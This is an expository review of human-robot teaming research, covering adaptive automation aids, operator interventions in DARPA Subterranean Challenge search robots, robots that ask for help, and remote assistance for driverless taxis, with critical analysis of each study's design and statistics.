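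### A team that outperformed both its members

*Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming* (De Visser and Parasuraman, 2011) is the study that most directly compares a multi-robot team with both of its members. In its first experiment, participants carried out a reconnaissance mission in a detailed simulation with air and ground vehicles, helped by an automatic target recogniser, which detects military targets. The experiment varied the recogniser's reliability (low, medium or high) and the participants' task load. Overall, the team showed synergy, meaning that it performed better than either the human or the recogniser alone. De Visser and Parasuraman concluded that teams can benefit from imperfect automation even when the operator is very busy.

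The abstract gives this as a single overall comparison. It does not state the three reliability levels, the size of the advantage, or how De Visser and Parasuraman worked out the two baselines. It also leaves open whether the team won at every level of reliability, which an overall average can hide. In this invented example, the team is better on average than both of its members but worse than the most reliable recogniser:

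| Recogniser's reliability | Recogniser alone | Operator alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Medium | 75% | 70% | 82% |
| High | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 70% | 82% |

The earlier accounting gives a reason to expect this pattern, since an operator who spoils a fixed share of the robot's correct outputs will spoil more of them as the robot improves. Task load also matters, because a busy operator is likely to find fewer targets alone, while the recogniser works as well as before. High load therefore makes it easier for the team to outperform the operator working alone, but harder for it to outperform the recogniser.

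Cummings and colleagues report how much a team outperformed its automation. In their simulation, two scouting aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. Each vehicle bid for tasks based on how much it calculated they would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took the task. Vehicles with spare time searched for new targets along the most promising path.

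A known weakness of the automation was that vehicles could neglect distant areas when searching. Each vehicle looked only four waypoints ahead, because the computing needed to plan a path grows exponentially with the path's length. The operator could mark a neglected area as a search task, which made the vehicles bid again. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the program also offered a new schedule, which the operator could accept or change.

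For the baseline, one person accepted every schedule at once and never added a search area, over 27 missions. This was about as close to the robots alone as the system allowed, because a human had to approve each plan and each use of weapons. The results for the active operators were:

| Measure | Active operators compared with the automation's own plans |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with new schedules every 30 or 45 seconds, no reliable difference at 120 seconds |
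| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time on track of known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The operators helped where the planner did not plan far enough ahead. They did not improve tracking, which the automation already did 79% to 99% of the time, or the positioning of the armed aircraft, which followed clear rules.

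Some of the active operators' advantage in area searched arose because the automation they were compared with updated its schedules too often. It covered more ground when new schedules arrived less often, because the vehicles then spent more time searching. With 120 seconds between schedules, its best setting, the automation searched about as much area as the active operators did. The operators still found over 20% more targets, presumably because they sent the vehicles to better places.

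A more serious problem is that Cummings and colleagues analysed only 9 of their 31 participants. These nine had followed the instruction to review the program's schedules whenever it offered them, and they changed about 30% of its plans. The other 22 ignored the prompts or responded only sometimes, and they performed significantly worse. The experiment therefore shows what a cooperative operator can add to capable robots, but not that the average participant added anything.

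### When the teammate's mistakes make work

A robot that acts by itself can make more work for the operator than an aid that only gives advice, because someone has to undo its mistakes. Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016), in *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, studied this with a tablet game in which a new spaceship appears every two seconds. The player draws a route from each ship to the planet of the same colour. If the player doesn't draw one within two seconds, an automated teammate draws a straight line. The teammate does not avoid collisions, so it needs a human partner.

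In an earlier experiment, 36 people scored higher when they played with a teammate that always chose the right planet than when they played without it. Hillesheim and Rusnock built a computer model that reproduced the team's scores, then made the teammate less reliable in the model. The average score fell from 7,116 with a perfect teammate to 4,120 with one that was right 90% of the time, which was lower than people scored with no teammate. Diagnostic aids, by comparison, are usually estimated to help until their reliability falls below about 70%.

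The model may be too pessimistic. About 150 ships appear in a five-minute game, so a 90% reliable teammate misroutes at most about 15 of them, and a loss of 3,000 points is at least 200 per misrouted ship. That is at least as much as the team would lose if every misrouted ship crashed, since a collision loses 100 points and the team also misses the 100 points for delivering the ship. In the model, players redraw routes just as they did with a perfect teammate, but real players might spot many of the errors in time or draw more of the routes themselves. Nobody tested the less reliable versions with live players.

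### Help that switches on when the operator needs it

Adaptive aiding is meant to relieve an overloaded operator without encouraging complacency during quiet periods, as constant help might. A program monitors some measurement and switches the help on when that measurement crosses a threshold.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* compares several ways to trigger adaptive help. An event in the mission, such as an incoming attack, is a simple trigger but doesn't reflect how the operator is coping. The operator's performance is a more direct sign, but measuring it can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. Physical signs of workload, such as heart rate, respond faster, though they had not yet proved reliable in rugged field conditions. They also vary a great deal between people, so the robot in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming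 with a closed-loop system* (2018) used a workload model fitted to each individual to offer help without waiting for a command. A program can also use a model of when operators usually struggle, or combine several triggers.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used performance as the trigger for adaptive help. Sixteen people each completed twelve five-minute missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. In every mission they had to identify 20 targets from the drone, deal with 7 stops by the ground vehicle, listen for their own call sign among 20 messages, and answer 4 questions about the situation. They also had to press a key each of the 8 times an icon moved on the map. That makes 59 events per mission, or about one every five seconds.

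The moving icons served as the trigger because people who are busy elsewhere tend to miss such changes. In a preliminary experiment, 16 participants noticed 35% of the movements that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle.

In the main experiment, the adaptive aid worked like this:

1. In the first half of the mission, the software counted how many of the first four icon movements the operator noticed.
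2. It compared the result with a threshold of 50%.
3. If the operator was below the threshold, a spoken and written message announced that a target recogniser was available, and the recogniser took over identifying the drone's targets.
4. The recogniser stayed on until the end of the mission. The operator still had to monitor its results and use them to choose a safe route for a platoon.

In other missions, the recogniser came on at the halfway point whatever the operator's score (fixed aid), or did not come on at all. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission:

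| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 23% | 43% | 58% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid clearly helped. The recogniser took over roughly 10 of the 30 or so events in the second half, and the operators used the attention this freed to watch the map and the radio. They also responded correctly to more call signs. The advantage of adaptive over fixed aid was statistically reliable for icon movements and workload, but not for the questions, of which there were only two in each half-mission. (The paper gives the improvement in noticing icon movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Its averages imply about 35%.)

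But adaptation is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of aid, because they were almost the same. In the adaptive condition, the recogniser came on in 60 of 64 missions, at the same point as the fixed aid. For the other four missions to account for a gap of 15 percentage points across all 64, operators would have had to score about 240 points higher in them, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same results when they left out the participants who had not received the aid. The gap may be due to chance or to something about the missions that the paper doesn't identify.

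The trigger was also imprecise. If an operator notices 35% of icon movements on average, each independently, there is a 44% chance that they notice at least two of the first four and so don't get help. An operator who notices 60% has an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two and getting help that was not intended for them. Counting over more movements would reduce these errors but delay the help.

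The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the team outperformed its recogniser, because Parasuraman and colleagues did not score target identification after the recogniser took it over. They measured how well the operators did their other tasks, so the gains are augmentation.

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an air traffic control experiment by Hilburn and colleagues that is a better test of timing, because its two conditions really did differ. Military controllers had an aid that worked out descent paths for aircraft. For some it was always on, and for others it came on only in heavy traffic. Pupil and heart rate measurements showed that the aid reduced the controllers' workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic.

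De Visser and Parasuraman's second experiment compared no recogniser, a recogniser that was always on, and an adaptive one tied to task load. Participants reported more trust, more self-confidence and a lower workload with the adaptive recogniser than with the always-on one or none. The abstract reports no advantage in mission performance for the adaptive recogniser.

Those benefits may not help a team to beat its robot. More trust should improve results if operators have been overruling a good recogniser, but it could worsen them if operators have been accepting a bad one's mistakes. A lower workload gives operators more time to check the recogniser's output, but they may spend that time on other things. Wiczorek and Meyer found that trust ratings are a poor guide to how people will use automation.

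### Who should switch the help on

An aid that switches itself on can surprise an operator. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* cites a warning by Billings and Woods that such systems may be hard to predict. Operators who value their manual skill may also resent a computer that decides when to take over. Letting the operator switch the aid on avoids both problems but adds another decision, often when the operator is busiest.

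As a compromise, the paper suggests that the system should at first either ask permission to switch on or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. Announcing suits an overloaded operator better, since the help still arrives if the operator is too busy to answer. The system should act without permission only in emergencies that threaten the crew.

The evidence on adaptive aiding is still fairly thin. *Teaming With Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found only 280 records in its database search, then excluded demonstrations without a control condition and papers that offered only a concept or a model. A study could qualify by measuring just one outcome, such as workload, trust or task performance. De Visser and Parasuraman's second experiment shows that a benefit in one of these does not guarantee a benefit in another.

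### Differences between operators

An assistant can help manage the robots instead of identifying targets. The US Army developed RoboLeader, a program that coordinates a group of ground robots and proposes new routes as the situation changes. This should reduce interaction time, because the operator can deal with one assistant instead of instructing each robot.

Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested RoboLeader with operators who managed four robots while looking for targets, answering messages and monitoring gauges. RoboLeader's recommendations were right 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors were mostly misses or mostly false alarms. The type of error affected how well operators found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which involve scanning the screen. The abstract does not specify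 which type did more harm. In the Army's earlier experiment with gunners, the more harmful type depended on the person.

Operators with higher spatial ability, the skill of picturing how objects and places relate to one another, were better at finding targets and editing routes. Attentional control, which is how well people say they can focus and shift their attention, made more difference to the secondary tasks of communication and gauge monitoring. In *Roboleader* (2010), Chen, Barnes and Qu report that participants with higher spatial ability also found more targets in an earlier RoboLeader experiment, and that the number of robots and attentional control both affected how heavy the workload felt.

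These differences can affect whether a team outperforms its robots, because the robots' score without a human is the same no matter who joins the team. One operator could therefore improve on the robots' performance while another, with the same robots and training, does not. The abstracts of the RoboLeader experiments don't report how the robots performed alone, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

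Experience with a particular robot also changes what an operator adds. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) had 12 people supervise a simulated armed ground vehicle whose ability to hit its targets was low, medium or high. Each person completed five missions at each level. Operators could take over and drive the vehicle closer to its target to make its shots more accurate, but were told to do so only if it would save time.

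At the lowest level, the vehicle almost always missed unless the operator stepped in, so the operator clearly helped. Missions with this vehicle became faster with practice, and operators' reported workload fell to the level of the other conditions. There was almost no improvement with the medium vehicle. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adjust more easily to a robot that is plainly bad than to one whose behaviour is hard to predict. Trust in the worst vehicle also rose over the five missions, from 58 to 78, while trust stayed at about 85 for the medium vehicle and 90 for the best. Operators seem to have learned to trust that the worst vehicle would fail in ways they could handle.

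The order of the vehicles also mattered. People who started with the worst vehicle later drove the better ones by hand more than people who had started with the best. Freedy and colleagues recommend training operators on a robot similar to the one they will use. But with 12 people spread over six possible orders, only about four started with each vehicle, so the effect needs testing with more people.

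## A field test of search robots with and without an operator

To find out what an operator adds, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, sent the same physical robots on search missions with and without someone directing them. Unlike simulated vehicles, these robots could catch their tracks in a fence or fall into a ditch. They ran software developed for a competition that ended in 2021, so the results reflect what autonomous robots could do at that time.

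### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Subterranean Challenge, a competition meant to help soldiers and first responders explore underground places too dangerous for people (DARPA, *Subterranean Challenge*). In the one-hour final, in a cavern in Kentucky, each team's robots looked for 40 hidden objects, such as backpacks, ropes, phones and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots, and that person could submit at most 45 reports. Scores ranged from 2 to 23 (DARPA, 2021). Two teams tied at the top, and CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, came second on the tie-break.

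Robinson and colleagues used CSIRO Data61's robots. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes them in detail. Some were 90 kg tracked vehicles, 78 cm wide, and the others were Spots, four-legged robots that can climb stairs. All carried the same cameras and laser scanner and built a shared map. The software created a task wherever mapped ground met unexplored space, and the robots bid against each other for each task. Every exploration task carried the same reward, so the robots chose mainly by distance. Kottege and colleagues had tried higher rewards for places likely to reveal a lot of new space, but the robots left narrow tunnels half explored to go to open areas.

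An operator could let the robots drive themselves, set points for a robot to drive to, or take over with a joystick. The team preferred directed autonomy, in which the robots kept driving themselves but the operator assigned them tasks or marked regions of the map to favour or avoid. A mark could also apply to everything beyond a junction, so the operator could favour a tunnel before anyone knew where it led.

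The operator also had to check the robots' reports. The team had set a lax detection threshold, and in the final the robots sent 203 reports, of which 174 were false.

### Twelve missions in six pairs

The main experiment took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Each day the researchers rearranged fences, barrels and barriers into a new course with ramps, stairs, narrow gaps and dead ends, and hid 16 objects in it. Two operators each completed two 30-minute missions a day on that course, first directing the robots and then leaving them to explore alone, which gave six matched pairs of missions. One pair used four robots, and the others used three.

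In the first mission of each pair, the operator could intervene at any time. In the second, the operator brought the robots to the starting point, released them, and could then only accept or reject their detections. In both missions, a safety pilot followed each robot and could press an emergency stop.

| | Operator directing | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
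| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Emergency stops and falls | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to submitting | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With an operator directing them, the robots found 94% of the objects, compared with 84% without one, and covered 11% more ground. They spent 70% of the time in directed autonomy and 12% exploring without any direction. Operators rarely drove the robots remotely, though the paper gives the share of time as 1.25% in one place and 7.6% in another. Operators reported significantly more mental, physical and time pressure when directing, and more effort, but they did not rate their performance any higher. There were five safety incidents, two in one condition and three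 in the other, which is almost no evidence about the operators' effect on safety.

### Where the gain came from

The paper lists every object in every mission, so the totals can be broken down by pair:

| Missions | Operator directing | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
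| Total | 90 | 79 |

The robots' total is 79 here because the published total of 81 includes two finds in mission 8 that came too late. A robot detected one object 31 seconds before the mission ended, but the operator looked at it only after time had run out. The robots detected the other object after the mission ended.

Missions 5 and 6 account for 7 of the 11 extra objects. Without those missions, the operator's side found 76 of 80 objects and the side without an operator found 72, or 74 with the late finds. Three of the six pairs tied, and the operator's side won the other three. But if directing the robots made no difference, one side or the other would still win all three about one time in four. The ties are also less informative than they look, because a side that finds 15 of the 16 objects on a course can improve by only one.

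The directed robots found 13 objects that the undirected robots missed, and missed 2 that the undirected robots found. The 13 resemble rescues and the 2 resemble spoiled cases, but the results come from separate missions, so some of the differences may be luck.

By the halfway point, the directed robots had detected 57 of the objects that eventually counted, compared with 49 for the undirected robots, and they led in four of the six pairs. Directing the robots therefore seemed to speed up the search, and not only on one course. But the operators had looked at only 46 of those 57 detections by then, compared with 47 of the 49 when they had nothing else to do. Directing the robots had taken up the time they needed for checking, so at halfway the rescuers would have known about no more survivors than without it. The operators had no instructions to check quickly, and they caught up in the second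 half, but 15 minutes could matter in a real rescue.

### The blocked passage

On the second day's course, an added obstacle made one passage very narrow. In mission 6, the undirected robots found six objects in the first twelve and a half minutes but only one more in the rest of the half hour. The operator, who was not allowed to help, saw a robot get past a chair in a narrow gap and then fail to continue because the software had generated no task on the far side. The operator thought a short stretch of remote driving or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. In mission 5, when the same operator could give that kind of help, the team found twice as many objects.

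Narrow gaps were a known difficulty. The main route planner used a 10 cm grid, while a tracked robot in an 80 cm doorway has only 1 cm to spare on each side. Kottege and colleagues had added a second planner that fine-tuned the robot's position within each grid square, and the tracked robots used it for about a fifth of their driving time in the final. The software also stopped using a connection on its map after a robot failed to make progress along it. This is sensible when a passage is blocked, but it can also rule out a gap that is tight but passable. Robinson and colleagues don't say whether this happened in mission 6.

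The undirected robots could sometimes manage the passage. In Mission 8, on the same course with the objects in the same places, they found 14 objects in time and the last two just afterwards. Two undirected missions on one course therefore differed by seven objects, as much as the largest gap between a directed mission and its undirected partner. Over all the missions, the directed robots found between 14 and 16 objects, and the undirected ones between 7 and 16. Perhaps the operator added little in most missions but a great deal in the rare one that would otherwise have gone badly. With only one bad run in six, the experiment can't show how often an operator would make that much difference.

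### How the design could have tilted the result

Both operators were experts who had each led about 50 runs with these robots and assisted in another 50, over at least two years. Someone less experienced would probably have added less and might have hindered the robots, so the result likely overstates what operators in general contribute. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* later included novices, using a simulator with the same software. Two people are also too few to show how much operators vary.

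The operator always directed the robots in the first mission of each pair. By the second, the operator had already seen many of the hidden objects, which makes them easier to recognise in a poor image and may partly explain the faster checking. This favours the undirected robots. The robots were also more worn by then, which would favour the directed ones. The order may also have affected later pairs. After watching the robots cope alone, the operators said they would interfere less in future. If they did, the two kinds of mission became more alike as the days went on. Alternating the order would have balanced the first two effects, but not the third.

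A human still checked every detection from the undirected robots, so the experiment shows what directing the robots adds when a person is already checking their reports. It understates what a person adds overall. If a program had submitted the first 45 of the 203 reports from the final, and the true ones were spread evenly among the 203, it would have sent in six or seven true reports. The team scored 23 points. A program that sent its most confident detections first should do better, but nobody tested one.

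The comparison overstates the value of steering, because operators in the directed missions could also correct a wrong label or position, which the rules forbade in the undirected ones. The operator of mission 1 said that at least one point came from working out on the map where an object had to be. Without that point, the directed robots would have lost that pair of missions 14 to 15.

The site may also have affected the results. CSIRO's team tested the robots there every week, and Kottege and colleagues say that the team's strengths and weaknesses came to reflect where it could practise. The software probably did better in Brisbane than it would in an unfamiliar mine, which would make the operator look less necessary. But the operators knew the site too, and one of them helped set up the experiment.

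The test also favoured the operators because Robinson and colleagues had placed radio relays around the course in advance, so the operators could usually reach their robots. In the final, one Spot was out of contact until about halfway through the hour. It climbed stairs, explored a subway platform and came down the other side without human help.

### What the operators contributed

Before the twelve missions, Robinson and colleagues had analysed the logs of four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the team staged after the pandemic cancelled DARPA's cave event (*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, 2021). Each run scored four points, for a total of 16 out of a possible 44. Ground robots detected 14 of the objects, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map. Operators drove robots remotely for less than nine minutes in four hours,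 mainly to send them into new areas, and Robinson and colleagues credit this driving with two additional detections. One run had much less robot activity than the others and still scored the same. Every run had an operator, so the runs can't show whether the human made the team better, but they suggested that the robots needed little help, which is why Robinson and colleagues designed the paired missions.

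In interviews after each of the twelve missions, the operators mostly said they had helped by sending robots to places that the software was slow to choose. The robots preferred nearby tasks, so they could spend a long time on small corners while a whole branch of the course lay unexplored. In mission 10, the undirected robots never entered one part of the tunnel. In mission 9, which was paired with it, the operator moved a robot to the tunnel halfway through the mission and thought part of the tunnel might otherwise have gone unsearched. Operators had helped Cummings and colleagues' simulated vehicles in much the same way.

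They also used knowledge that the software lacked. One operator knew that a Spot could get a foot stuck between large rocks, which the robot's map was too coarse to show. In the competition, a Spot fell on the same stretch of train track in both preliminary rounds, each time within about ten minutes of the start. For the final, the supervisor marked the approach to the tracks as an area to avoid, and the Spot sent into that part of the course kept going for about 40 minutes. The other Spot had fallen in a distant cavern, and the first passed close enough to collect some of its data and relay them.

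The same supervisor was also a bottleneck. In the last minutes of the final, with most of the robots out of action, the supervisor was driving the remaining tracked vehicle by joystick to recover data from the others. One more successful report would have won the competition, and the robots had picked up signals from a gas source and two phones, but the supervisor was too busy to locate them.

Taking control sometimes did direct harm. One operator recalled a cave run, separate from the twelve missions, in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy, took over manually, and made the robots roll over, damaging them. Operators also did not always have a good reason to step in. One mentioned "panic" when asked what had prompted a switch to remote driving in mission 7. The operator of mission 5, the mission in which intervening helped most, felt more inclined to intervene than the day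 before, and could not tell whether this was because of the harder course or a bad mood after trouble with the robots.

By the third day, the operators were more willing to leave the robots alone. After mission 12, the operator said that the robots had done exactly what he would have done and probably covered the course faster. The detection times support his view, since the undirected robots found their sixteenth object nearly four minutes sooner than the robots he had directed that same day.

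## When an operator should step in

The operators in Brisbane could not tell which of their own interventions had been worthwhile, because nobody saw what the robots would have done otherwise. Yet that is the comparison that matters:

value of an intervention = result with it − result without it, from the same starting point

Researchers can use a simulation to estimate what a robot would have done without the operator's help. They save the state of the simulated robot at the moment the operator steps in, then run the simulation forward twice, once with the operator's instruction and once without. Suppose a chair blocks the robot's way, and the operator's waypoint leads it to explore another 60 m² in five minutes. If the robot would have explored only 20 m² in that time without help, the waypoint added 40 m². If it would have got past the chair by itself and explored 70 m², the waypoint reduced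 the explored area by 10 m², even though the operator saw a stuck robot start to move.

The result can also depend on how far ahead the simulation runs. For example, an instruction that sends the robot quickly down a dead end looks good in a ten-second simulation but bad in a five-minute one.

### Novices and experienced operators

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* used this method with 27 staff and students from CSIRO and Monash University. Each supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnels. The researchers designed each tunnel so the robot would run into trouble at a known point, such as a narrow passage or a dead end. Everyone watched the same recording of the robot and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers simulated what the robot would do next.

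The researchers classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and only 5 as experienced. Novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups waited until closer to the failure, which the researchers set at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. The robot explored more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

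The experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of better waypoints, because the groups also differed in where they sent the robot. Experienced participants pointed it away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often turned it the wrong way, and in the first tunnel they directed it into the narrow passage. Allowing only one intervention also made early help look worse than it would be in practice, because a novice who had already intervened could not help when the robot got stuck later.

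In the third tunnel, the robot did better when left alone. It met no serious difficulty until near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake. Earlier help interrupted a robot that was exploring well.

Experienced operators probably helped more than novices, but the statistics leave the size of the difference uncertain. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each participant made four of them. Its published figures imply 112 data points, which leaves four for the robot alone, one per tunnel. That is too few for a p-value of 0.13 to show that novices add nothing. The test across all the groups gave p = 0.036, which is too high to be consistent with the values below 0.001 reported for individual pairs of groups, if both came from the same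 analysis.

Novices seemed unaware that they were helping less. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

### How long to wait

One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a stuck robot, because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often robots free themselves and what else the operator could be doing.

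Suppose a team's robots stop 20 times during a mission. Half of the stops clear on their own within 10 seconds, the rest need the operator, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. An operator who reacts at once spends 400 seconds on interventions. An operator who waits 10 seconds each time makes only the 10 necessary interventions, which take 200 seconds, but the robots that need help stand still for an extra 100 seconds in total. With several robots to supervise, the operator should probably wait. With one robot and nothing else to do, reacting at once may be better, as long as unnecessary help does no harm.

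Waiting is a bad idea when the robot's position is getting worse. A tracked vehicle sliding towards a hole may fall in within 10 seconds, while one resting against a wall will stay where it is.

### When a robot should ask for help

If the robot asks for help, the operator doesn't have to watch it constantly. The robot needs a way to detect that it is failing, and the simplest is a fixed rule. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. A rule like this can't distinguish a robot that is about to free itself from one that is stuck for good. It also doesn't account for whether a human could help.

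A better rule is to ask when

expected progress with help − expected progress alone > cost of interrupting the operator

Deciding when a robot should ask for help follows the same reasoning as referring doubtful images, except that a robot can put off the decision and see what happens. A robot stuck at a locked door should not ask for help if a remote operator can't open the door either. Interrupting the operator takes time away from other robots and from checking detections, and frequent unnecessary requests create a cry-wolf effect.

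Jiang and colleagues trained a program to decide when an operator should step in, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. The program learned from recordings of 134 simulated missions, based on data from the earlier study of 27 people. Its inputs included the robot's recent movements, nearby obstacles and the time since the last alert. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with human help. It came to alert the operator mostly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it also predicted that help would work.

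However, the reward was flawed because an alert earned between 6 and 11 points if a human then helped and the robot made progress, even if the robot would have made the same progress alone. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues simulated 40 randomly chosen robot states with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). That interval implies a standard deviation of about 4 m² between states, so help probably reduced exploration in very few of them.

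This is good evidence that help can be useful, but the helpers were computer models of human operators, and they answered every request immediately. The replay also didn't measure the value of the program's timing, so Jiang and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions to test it. With simulated experts answering, the robot explored 232 m² under the learned program and 199 m² under the fixed rule. With simulated novices, it explored 217 m² and 190 m².

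They then tested the program with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a real Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
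| Time from alert to renewed exploration | n/a | 14 s | 11 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned program led to the largest explored area and the lowest workload, and both advantages were statistically reliable. The difference in recovery time was not. Multiplying the averages suggests that the fixed rule produced about eight successful alerts per session and the learned program about seven. The fixed rule also produced about nine unsuccessful ones, compared with four. So the learned program's main advantage may have been that it wasted less of the operator's attention. (The success rates slightly favour the program that asks less often, because an alert counted as successful only if progress came before the next alert.)

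Participants could place waypoints whenever they liked, even in sessions without alerts, so no session had the robot working entirely alone. The test therefore shows that good alerts improve a team, but not that the team outperformed its robot.

### Comparing a run with successful ones

A robot arm that is failing to hang up a mug may keep moving the whole time, so a rule based on standing still won't catch the problem. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, developed a detector that compares what the robot has seen so far with recordings of people doing the same task:

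1. The robot's vision software turns each camera image into a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
2. The detector matches the sequence of summaries from the current run with the sequence from each of the human demonstrations, and scores how far the run is from the closest one.
3. If the score passes a threshold based on earlier successful runs, the detector raises a warning.
4. The arm moves back to an earlier point at which the score was much lower, and a human puts the objects back if necessary.
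5. The request joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over the arm by remote control.
6. The software later trains on the recorded correction.

On four real tasks, including folding a towel and pouring marbles into a bowl, the detector had an average accuracy of nearly 95%. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it did not flag. It did worse in a separate comparison on hanging up a mug, where it caught 78% of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of the successful runs. It sometimes flagged a slow grasp that would have succeeded, and it could be late to detect a subtle early mistake.

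Even a detector that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags only 5% of successful runs makes many unnecessary requests for help when the robot rarely fails. If half of 1,000 runs fail, the detector raises 475 correct warnings and 25 false ones. If only 5% fail, it raises about 48 of each, so half of the operator's trips to the controls are unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues alternated three rounds of work with two rounds of training. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA, compared with 8.8 with Sirius, an earlier method that needs a person to watch the robot constantly. ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, since moving the arm back creates extra work for the human. But the success rate also rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the increase with Sirius, so the drop in interventions wasn't only due to the detector missing failures.

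These figures mainly show the robot improving through human corrections. ARMADA's ability to share human help among several arms may be more relevant to the team. With three arms folding towels at once, it collected more than twice as much human intervention data as with one arm in the same time.

### From alert to action

Taking over from a robot, or handover, involves four steps. In the collapsed building, they might go like this:

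1. Notice: the operator, who is checking images from another robot, sees the alert (5 seconds).
2. Understand: the operator finds the robot on the map and works out from its camera that a pipe is blocking its left track (10 seconds).
3. Decide: the operator chooses between reversing, going round and leaving the robot to try again (5 seconds).
4. Act: the operator places a waypoint, and the robot receives it and starts to move (5 seconds).

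Handing control to the operator takes 25 seconds in this invented example. If the robot is stuck, the team loses 25 seconds of searching. If it is slipping and will roll over in 10 seconds, even a skilled operator will take over too late to save it. Suppose an operator could correct 80% of the robot's failures given unlimited time, but only half of those failures leave enough time for the handover. The operator can then correct only 40% of all failures.

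Late help can also undo the robot's own progress. If the robot works its way past the pipe after 15 seconds, a waypoint that arrives 10 seconds later may pull it back towards the obstacle, because the operator based it on a scene that has since changed.

If the robot asks for help earlier, the operator has more time to respond, but there are more false alarms because early signs of trouble are less certain. The robot can also stop somewhere safe before it asks, so that a slow answer only causes a delay. Similarly, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers their request.

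### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are now the largest test of robots that ask for help. Waymo's cars can send questions to people in remote centres, who give information or suggest a path but do not steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

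Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help, and all of them refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did say in its letter that requests per mile had fallen over time, and that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now. This shows that its cars need less help with one kind of problem, but not how often they need help overall.

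If most Waymo requests resolve themselves, most answers would come too late to matter. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the cars send requests even in some situations where they could confidently proceed, and they keep driving while they wait. An unneeded request therefore does little harm as long as agents are free.

Waymo said that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene. Sending the data accounts for little of this, since the typical one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds to its American centres and 0.25 seconds to those in the Philippines. The human steps of the handover take longer, and so does waiting for a free agent when all of them are busy.

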